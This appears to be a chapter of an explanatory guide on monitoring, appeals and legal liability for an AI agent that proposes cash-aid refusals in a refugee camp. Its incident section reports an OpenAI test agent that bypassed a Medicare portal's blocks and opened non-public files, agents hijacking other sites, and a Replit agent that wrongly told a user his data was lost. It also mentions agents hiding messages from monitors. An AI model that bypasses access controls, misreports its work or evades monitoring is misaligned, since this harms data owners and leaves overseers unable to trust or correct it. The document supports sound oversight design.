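| Independent auditor | A sample of files, logs and outcomes | Usually nothing directly | Events between audits |
| Regulator | Whatever reports, complaints or inspections reveal | The system, where the law allows | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Affected community | Who has gone without cash, and how staff behaved | Whatever the community standard or a contract allows | The agent's part in what went wrong |

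Residents may be the first to know that a neighbour has no money, but they can't check the operations team's log to find out why. The operations team may never hear about the neighbour, so monitoring depends on passing information between parties as well as collecting it.

There are also limits to what the aid organisation can stop. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can control them all, but it can't control other organisations' agents that work with its own under shared rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. If the camp's agent sends a query to another charity and that charity's agent marks the family as a suspected fraud, switching off the camp's agent won't remove the mark.

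### A log the agent cannot alter

Monitoring starts with a log that the agent can't edit. The harness should write an entry for every tool call, with the time, the model version, the request, the result and the key the agent used. The entries should go to storage that accepts additions but no changes. An agent's own account of its work can't replace the log, as a Replit user found when the coding agent wrongly told him his data was unrecoverable.

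An administrator might still alter the log, perhaps after a scandal. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. Each new fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

Fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Anyone who changes an entry in the log has to recalculate its fingerprint and all the later ones. An administrator could do that, so the organisation should send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as an auditor or a residents' committee. If the log no longer produces the fingerprint the outsider holds, someone has changed the log. The outsider doesn't need to see any family's data.

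An authentic log can still leave out what matters to families. In the approval records, a wrongful refusal that a caseworker approved looks the same as a correct one. The records also don't show whether an approved payment arrived. Suppose 20 of 750 approved payments fail each week because the name on a payment card doesn't match the registry. The approval records would show 750 families helped, although only 730 received the money. The organisation has to connect the approval records to the payment records, then count the families still waiting, by language.

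Even useful patterns in the approval records can't be explained without looking at outcomes. CDAC Network tells donors to treat consistent override rates among caseworkers as a possible sign of harm. A steady rate could mean that the agent keeps making the same mistake and nobody fixes it, or that caseworkers habitually reject about the same share of proposals regardless of what the files contain.

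### What random checks can find

The camp's caseworkers check 50 randomly chosen approvals a week, and 2% of the agent's approvals are wrong. If each check is an independent draw, the chance that they find no errors is:

P(no errors found) = (1 − share of wrong approvals)^(number of checks)

The chance of finding nothing wrong in 50 checks is 0.98^50, or 0.36. In more than a third of weeks, the caseworkers would miss all 15 wrong approvals the agent had proposed. Over four weeks they make 200 checks, and the chance of finding nothing falls to 0.98^200, or 0.02.

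This assumes that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they don't, a clean result becomes more likely:

| Share of errors that checkers recognise | Chance that 50 checks find none | Chance that 200 checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The last row uses the catch rate the camp assumed for rushed reviews when it compared review plans. Checkers with that catch rate would have a one-in-five chance of a clean month.

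One week without errors in the sample is therefore weak reassurance. Even if the checkers made no mistakes, a sample of 50 would contain no wrong approvals about 5% of the time at an error rate of almost 6%, or about 44 wrong approvals a week. With a sample of 200, the same would be true at an error rate of 1.5%.

Careful review leaves about 2.5 wrongful refusals a week, or 1.1% of the refusals that go out, so sampling is less likely to find one. Investigators who visited ten randomly chosen refused families every week would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of finding no wrongful refusal in three months. Their chances would improve if they visited more minority-language families, who suffer more of these errors, but they would then need to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

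Relying on complaints costs less than making visits, but some groups complain more than others. In a year, careful review would leave about 78 wrongful refusals of minority-language families and 52 of other families. Suppose half of the other families wrongly refused complain, but only a tenth of the minority-language families do, perhaps because the complaint form isn't in their language. The office would receive about eight complaints from minority-language families and 26 from other families. Anyone who judged the problem by counting complaints would conclude, incorrectly, that the other families were wrongly refused more often.

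### Checking the automated monitor

Nobody can read every log entry, so the aid organisation might use software to do it. Suppose an automated monitor checks all 1,000 cases a week and flags 80% of the agent's 40 wrong proposals and 5% of the 960 right ones. That produces 80 alerts, 32 of them for wrong proposals. Staff who only investigate alerts would find the 48 false alarms but miss the eight wrong proposals among the 920 unflagged cases. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, they also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

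The missed errors may also be concentrated in one group, since a monitor that uses the same model as the agent may misread the same names. A monitor could miss all 15 wrongful refusals of minority-language families, whom the language requirement is supposed to protect, and still have a catch rate of 62.5% if it caught every other error.

Planted errors can test the monitor as well as the caseworkers, provided that the errors cover every language and staff repeat the test after each model update. The organisation should also compare the number of cases the monitor has read with the number in the registry, because a crashed monitor sends no alerts and staff can mistake this for a week without problems.

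More capable agents could also be harder to monitor. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is agents evading monitoring by hiding messages to one another in ordinary-looking output. They also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. An aid organisation doesn't have to expect its cash-aid agent to send hidden messages, but it shouldn't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next.

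### When to pause the agent

The organisation and the residents should agree before launch on what triggers a pause, so that the agent doesn't keep working while people debate whether an alert is serious enough. Some triggers need a threshold, but others need little judgement, such as a change to the status field made with the agent's key, a broken hash chain, a monitor that has stopped working or a failed language test.

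Suppose the agent must stop preparing approvals if the week's 50 checks find at least four errors. At the usual error rate of 2%, this would happen by chance in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the rule would stop the agent within one week 75% of the time and within two weeks 94% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three errors would catch the change within a week 89% of the time, but would cause about four false alarms a year. These figures again assume that the checkers make no mistakes.

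Pausing the agent should not stop cash from reaching families. That is possible only if the organisation has kept enough caseworkers to do the agent's work.

### The card, the owner and the missing auditor

CDAC Network's SAFE AI Framework combines many of these arrangements. Its central record is the Transparency Card, which covers the system's purpose, suppliers, data, risks and performance, the community's role, and who is accountable. The organisation publishes the card before launch and updates it after reviews, incidents and model changes. A frontline worker should be able to share the card with a resident during a routine interaction.

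The card names one person with the authority to pause, change or withdraw the system. The framework uses several titles for this role, including Accountable Senior Owner. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cyber security, similarly advises organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks of their AI use. Having a single owner makes it harder to assume that someone else will act, provided that someone covers when she is away. But she also approved the launch, so pausing the system can look like admitting she was wrong. CDAC Network explicitly rejects that view, but a donor might still hold it.

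The framework requires a review of each agent's outputs and action logs at least once a month. High-volume or community-facing systems in the two higher risk tiers also need a full reassessment at least every three months, or immediately after a trigger such as a model update. Each review must end in one of five recorded outcomes: continue using the system, adjust how people use it, send the problem to the supplier, pause use, or withdraw the system. If the supplier has to fix a problem, full use should not resume until someone has independently verified the fix.

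The incident process has to work from the first day. Incidents include privacy breaches, actions the agent had no authority to take, and outputs that staff acted on and later found materially wrong, with real consequences for people. A wrongful refusal that gets past a caseworker therefore counts as an incident once someone discovers it. The camp would have about 130 of these a year even with careful review, so an empty incident record would mean nobody was finding them. CDAC Network advises organisations that have recorded no incidents over a long period to question whether their reporting works.

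The framework leaves each organisation to monitor itself, approve its own launch and decide whether to continue. CDAC Network acknowledges this and plans a second phase in which an independent body would audit systems against common standards, at no cost to organisations in the Global South. As of the May 2026 edition, this phase was still being developed in consultation with donors. Until such a body exists, organisations can at least include a right to audit in their contracts with providers, so that a future auditor can get the evidence.

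### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how several organisations can each fail to notice what an agent has done. OpenAI had asked an internal test agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent used a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

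Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The breach took place on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
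| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, but nobody there noticed the breach in them for weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company discovered it while reviewing training incidents after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is reasonable, since false alarms waste other people's time, but the portal stayed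 online with the same weakness, and somebody else could have used it.

Services Australia had missed the breach too, although its security operations centre works around the clock. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. The email went unread for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

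The Australian National Audit Office had already found in 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations. The auditors were particularly concerned about recovery from a major attack, so they didn't exactly predict this failure. An agency can still be bad at noticing intrusions after accepting an audit's recommendations.

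The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Information Age reports that a representative of the responsible minister had suggested advising the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". The public found out in late September, when the prime minister announced the breach.

The government's first account was also incomplete. The deputy prime minister called the agents' contact with three other government websites entirely normal, but Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. Residents who receive a quick account of an incident in the camp should therefore expect corrections, and the organisation should plan to send them.

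Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, although the alarm didn't prevent the hack.

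OpenAI was also searching its old records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Information Age reports that the company was using its AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The number of incidents it finds depends partly on what those models detect. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was reporting on itself when it told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

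Self-reporting had already failed in another case. Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged they had known for weeks. Journalists and the staff who talk to them can therefore act as monitors when official channels don't work. The public AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707, but it can't include incidents that stay secret.

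Australia may eventually require companies to report such incidents. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator. The government did not publish the review's findings. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email, was one of the agencies that took part in the review and helped to assess the government's response to the email.

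The camp's agent would have far narrower permissions than OpenAI's test agent, so it is more useful to compare the people around the two agents than the agents themselves. The aid organisation should give outsiders an address for reports about its agent, have someone read the reports every day, and set a deadline for telling residents about an incident even if the facts are incomplete.

### Residents as monitors

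Some American cities have bodies of residents that oversee surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers. Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must bring a proposed technology and the rules for its use to the commission before the city council votes. Departments must also report on the technology every year. In 2019 the commission supported a ban on the city's use of facial recognition, and the council adopted it.

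These bodies advise elected councils, which make the final decisions. In 2023 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board recommended against a police plan for streetlight cameras with licence plate readers, but the city council approved the plan. Something similar happened to Amsterdam's Participation Council. The annual report may be the most useful part of Oakland's model for the camp, because it gives residents a regular chance to question a decision after seeing its effects. However, each department reports on its own technology.

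A residents' committee in the camp could collect its own evidence. With families' consent, it could list those who had waited too long for cash and compare the list with the organisation's figures. It could also choose some of the files the auditor examines, which would make it harder for the organisation to prepare a flattering sample. The committee could pause the agent only if residents had secured that power in their standard.

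Monitoring creates risks for families as well as benefits. A log of every registry search can become a second copy of the registry, which would be useful to anyone looking for a particular refugee. The organisation can log case numbers instead of names and store the list that matches them separately. The committee mostly needs totals, but even those can identify people. If a weekly total shows that the agent wrongly refused one family from a small language group, neighbours may guess which one. Publishing totals monthly reduces this risk but delays warnings about wrongful refusals.

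Deleting logs quickly would also protect families, but it would destroy evidence. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have found the breach. The camp could keep detailed logs for a few months under strict access rules, and only totals after that.

Independence is also difficult to arrange. An auditor hired by the aid organisation has a reason to please it, and a donor that pays for the audit may want good news about a programme it funds. One reasonable compromise is for the donor to pay, the residents to help choose the auditor, and the contract to require publication whatever the result. The organisation's staff understand its systems better than outsiders do, and they can explain them to the auditor without writing the conclusions.

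The organisation may also object that money for monitoring could go to families instead. In the camp, caseworkers already fit the 50 weekly checks of approvals into their schedule. Visiting ten refused families, at an hour each, might add ten hours a week. That is a lot of time for a small office, but without the visits it would learn about wrongful refusals mainly from families who complain.

Residents' time is easier to overlook because it may not appear in any budget. Five committee members who each spend four hours a week on monitoring would work more than 1,000 hours a year. If a third party paid them a fixed fee regardless of what they found, they would be compensated for that time and freer to criticise the organisation. Some residents will still prefer to spend their time on something else, and the organisation has to monitor its agent whether or not anyone volunteers.

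## Appeals, legal duties and liability when a supervised agent causes harm

Even with careful review, about 2.5 families a week in the camp are wrongly refused. Suppose one is a family of six who speak the minority language, and a clerk misspelled the father's name at registration. The agent searched under every spelling variant on its list, found nothing and proposed a refusal. A caseworker spent 12 minutes on the file, didn't think of another spelling, and approved the refusal.

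Several people could have prevented this, and each of them owes the family something different now:

| Who | What could have prevented the refusal | What they owe the family now |
|---|---|---|
| Registry clerk | Checking the spelling with the father | A corrected record |
| Provider | Testing the agent on more names from the minority language | Information about what went wrong, and a fix |
| Aid organisation | Employing more caseworkers who read the language | An explanation, an appeal and the missing money |
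| Caseworker | Trying another spelling | An honest account of what she checked |
| Donor | Paying for those caseworkers | Permission to spend grant money on correcting mistakes |

Everyone in the table can plausibly blame someone else. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls this the "many hands problem", in which the developer made reasonable design choices, the monitoring team was looking for other things, and the deployer didn't anticipate the failure in its policies. The family can't investigate any of that. The simplest solution is for the aid organisation to answer to the family for the whole mistake, since it chose to use the agent, and then settle with the provider how to split the cost.

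Some refusals have causes that none of these people could fix by working more carefully. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data or calibration, from political ones, in which officials never properly authorised a trade-off between values. He argues that reviewing outputs at the end of the process does not change those earlier choices. The misspelled name is an administrative error, and an appeal can correct it. If the family had instead lost its cash because the organisation prioritised smaller households without asking residents, an appeal about the facts in the file would fail, because those facts would be correct.

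### Notice and reasons

The residents' standard gives every refused family a reason and a week to appeal. How much this helps depends on how specific the reason is. "Criteria not met" gives the father nothing to dispute, but "We found no registration for you under these four spellings" lets him see the mistake at once, even if he knows nothing about AI.

The letter should also tell him that an agent prepared his file. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) notes that people may not know that AI materially influenced a decision about them, and that a general account of how a system works may not help them understand their own case. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as monitoring and technical controls.

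The agent shouldn't write the reason for a refusal by itself, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its proposal. Software can list the searches and documents from the log, and the caseworker can add the rule she applied. If she can't state a reason in her own words, she probably isn't ready to refuse.

Some families never get a letter. If an application stays at "incomplete", nobody has formally refused it, so the family has nothing to appeal. The organisation could fix this by treating any application without an outcome after two weeks as a refusal for the purpose of appeals.

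A week is also short for a family that has to find someone to read the letter to them. The organisation could accept spoken appeals, start the week once someone has explained the letter to the family, and hear late appeals when there is a good excuse. These changes are a small burden compared with the harm of denying an eligible family money because it missed a date.

### An appeal to someone new

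The appeal should go to someone other than the caseworker who approved the refusal. To reverse it, that caseworker would have to admit a mistake, and she is likely to read the file the same way again. The new reviewer needs the original documents, access to the registry, help from someone who reads the family's language, and the power to change the outcome without the first caseworker's consent. The reviewer also shouldn't rely on a file prepared by the same agent, because the agent might repeat the same empty search and lead her to the same mistake.

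Handling appeals wouldn't take much time. If families appeal at the rates assumed for complaints in the camp's monitoring example, about 34 of the year's 130 wrongly refused families will appeal. If 2% of the 11,700 correctly refused applicants also appeal, that adds 234. The total of 268 is about five appeals a week, which would take two and a half hours at 30 minutes each.

The larger problem is that 96 of the 130 wrongly refused families don't appeal. Of the 130, 78 speak a minority language, and a tenth of those appeal. If better translation raised that share to half, the number of justified appeals would rise from 34 to 65. Half of the wrongful refusals would still go unchallenged, so the organisation can't rely on families to find its errors one at a time.

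The organisation should therefore use each successful appeal to look for similar cases. When the father wins, someone should add the missing spelling to the list, rerun the search for every earlier refusal that followed an empty result, and reopen any case where the search now finds a match. The organisation should contact those families itself and pay them from the date they should first have received cash. Otherwise only the family that complained gets paid, even if neighbours have the same misspelled name.

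A family that borrowed at high interest or sold its tools during an appeal is still worse off after receiving full back payments. Paying everyone while they appeal would avoid much of this harm, but it would also pay families who don't qualify and might encourage more of them to appeal. Residents could reasonably choose a smaller emergency payment during the appeal.

### How a few appeals can hide many errors

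American health insurance provides an example of how little appeals can reveal. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, a large insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the public insurance programme for older people. The suit concerns nH Predict, a prediction tool from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Although the tool isn't an AI agent, the dispute over who makes the decisions is much the same.

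According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient with a database of six million others to predict how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override patients' doctors and stop paying for care, even though it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. They also allege that UnitedHealth counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing.

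Both figures are weak evidence of how often the denials are wrong. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, meaning they believe it but haven't yet proved it. The 0.2% appeal rate comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't establish a 90% error rate. Out of 1,000 denials, two patients would appeal and one or two would win, which would be almost no evidence about the other 998. UnitedHealth denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

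Better figures come from the inspector general of the US health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers then reversed 95% of the ones appealed. For every 1,000 denials, that works out as follows:

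| Out of 1,000 denials | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 171 |
| Appealed and upheld | 9 |
| Never appealed | 820 |

If none of the 820 unappealed denials was wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 17% of these cases. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share was 95%. The true share is presumably in between, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but data on appeals alone isn't enough to determine it.

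The camp's figures show the same problem. If appeal reviewers make no mistakes, 34 of the 268 appeals succeed, a reversal rate of 13%. If only wrongly refused families had appealed, the rate would have been 100%, with the same 130 wrongful refusals. Because the rate depends so heavily on who appeals, a low one isn't evidence that an organisation's refusals are sound.

A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the information available. A doctor may have sent new records, or the insurer may have stopped contesting the claim. *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage so that no patient can exhaust the process and go to court. Still, the inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied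 some patients necessary care, and was concerned about the denials nobody appealed.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. These are official findings about naviHealth's denials, but they don't show what part nH Predict played in them. A 97% reversal rate is also only slightly above the 95% for all insurers, so the problem seems to be wider than one company's software.

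Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests of all kinds in 2023, and patients appealed about 12% of those denials, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers. That left about 2.8 million denials unchallenged.

### What the court has decided about nH Predict

UnitedHealth's defence is essentially that a human was in the loop. A naviHealth spokesman told reporters the tool was only a guide to the care a patient may need, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. The company also insists that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

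On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrode them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. A win for either side therefore wouldn't establish whether nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time or whether UnitedHealth's denials were medically right.

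No court has decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve, and oversight by the company's internal AI Review Board, but not the tool's source code. She also noted that a US Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase.

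The order also covers records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. These could be the most important documents in the case, because the plaintiffs allege that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions and could lose their jobs if they didn't. UnitedHealth denies this. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, though such a target might apply to an average across many patients. If the allegation is true, staff had little practical freedom to disagree with the tool, even though they were formally allowed to.

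UnitedHealth admits that the full appeals process has five stages and that patients can appeal to independent organisations, which can restore benefits in individual cases. The plaintiffs argue that no individual appeal can challenge the systematic process behind the denials. UnitedHealth disputes this. An outside appeal body for the camp would need the power to order the organisation to search for other cases with the same cause, a power these reviewers apparently lack.

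The patients want more than payment for care. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that everyone in the group overpaid for insurance because the promised human review was part of what they had bought. If the court accepts this, a company could owe money for a sham review even to customers whose claims it never denied. Alternatively, the patients ask for compensation for the broken contract terms. On 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

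The court hasn't certified a class in the case, so the plaintiffs can't yet represent other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for them to request certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a further scheduling order on 18 September, so those dates may have moved.

Families in the camp probably have no contract to sue over, as the Medicare Advantage patients did. The promise in the aid organisation's brochure that "a person decides" may not be legally binding. To enforce their community standard, residents would need the organisation to sign it as an agreement stating that individual families can rely on it.

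### Laws that require a reviewer and laws that require review to work

Most laws on human oversight require an organisation to have a person approve decisions, which is easy to check. To some extent, they also require that the person's review achieve something, which is harder to check.

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies, private organisations that provide public services and some other deployers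 must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment covers the groups likely to suffer harm, the oversight arrangements and the procedure for complaints.

The EU postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The deployer chooses the overseer, so McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, is right to complain that nobody specifies who that person is. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so McClune's complaint that nobody specifies how to enforce the duty is overstated. But the Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A deployer could appoint trained people with real authority who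 still miss most of its wrongful refusals.

The Act might not cover the camp's agent. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public assistance, but only when a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses them. A charity that distributes private donations would probably fall outside that category, and the Act would not normally apply to an organisation based outside the EU that works in a camp outside the EU.

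Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is older and already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22.

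In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited when an organisation can argue that its software only produces a score and somebody else decides. The case was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the bank could have pointed to its own human decision and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, which would have left a gap in the law.

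By the same reasoning, the camp agent's proposed refusals could count as decisions if caseworkers rely heavily on them. But a high approval rate wouldn't prove that they do, because 90% of the agent's refusals are correct and even a perfect caseworker would approve those. A court would have to look at what the actual caseworker read, how long she took and whether she could realistically have reached another result.

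UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what this phrase should mean. According to Crick, the committee concluded that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and enough time to act on that view. The report's recommendations don't change the law, but they may influence how regulators and courts interpret the phrase.

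Some American states require human involvement in particular decisions. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone doesn't by itself ensure a good review, because an employer could add a manager who agrees with every AI recommendation. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since mid-2026, goes further for health insurance. Before an insurer denies a claim or treatment request on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review the case individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This seems to rule out signing off on denials in batches without opening the files, as reporters described at Cigna.

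| Rule | What it requires of the human | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system; competent, trained and supported | How many errors the overseer must catch |
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than a token part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | When a deployer relies too strongly on a score |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement | How much time and independence are enough |
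| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director's own judgement on each denial | How an outsider can tell whether she used it |

Arizona's rule comes closest to the camp residents' requirement that a person read every file before a refusal. Both rules govern how people make decisions, and neither would help the family with the misspelled name, since the caseworker did read the file and use her own judgement. To protect that family, a law would also have to regulate results, for example by requiring organisations to measure their wrongful refusals and reopen similar cases.

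### Rights for a community

None of these rules gives an affected community the right to refuse a system or set its standards. The Article 27 assessment must identify groups the system could harm, but those groups have no right to write or approve the assessment. The rights to an explanation and to contest a decision belong to individuals.

People can sometimes combine their claims. The GDPR allows suitable non-profit organisations to complain on behalf of people who authorise them, and EU law lets consumers bring collective actions, including over breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, people can bring a class action if a court certifies the class. These procedures help when one person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. But they combine individual claims after harm has happened, whereas the camp's residents want a say before the agent starts work.

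The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples offers one legal model for a right that belongs to a group. It calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representatives, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The declaration isn't binding by itself, it doesn't cover refugees as such, and governments dispute how close consent comes to a veto. Still, it shows that lawyers can draft a collective right without first settling every question about who speaks for the group.

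### Who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from software makers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence or presume a defect in some cases. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, while older products stay under the old rules. Claimants sue under their own country's law, so they may have to wait for the new rules if that country misses the deadline.

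Even where the new rules apply, they would rarely help a family like the one in the camp. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination by itself or purely financial loss, such as money that a family should have received but didn't. If a child became seriously ill because the family couldn't buy food, the parents might have a claim, but they would have to prove that the defect in the agent caused the illness.

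The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers, so it doesn't make the aid organisation liable for understaffing its review. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a deployer therefore depend mostly on national laws about negligence, contracts and public administration, and on data protection law.

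The aid organisation can deal with part of this in its contract, which could require the provider to preserve evidence, help with appeals and pay a share of the cost when an update causes wrongful refusals. A small charity may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company. In that case it should budget for the mistakes itself, because the family's claim to the money doesn't depend on whether the organisation can recover it from someone else.

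### The person who takes the blame

When something goes wrong, investigators can easily identify the caseworker, because her name is on the refusal. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, even though they may have had very little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

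One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts emphasised the pilots' errors, though they had to take over suddenly from a system that usually flew the plane. The Mondaq commentary on AI agents does much the same, stating that the flight management system was providing accurate information and that the pilots lacked the habit of trusting their own judgement. Leaving out the blocked sensors makes the crash look more like a purely human failure than it was.

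A more recent example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car that Uber was testing in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the car's safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone and that the car alerted her too late. She was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

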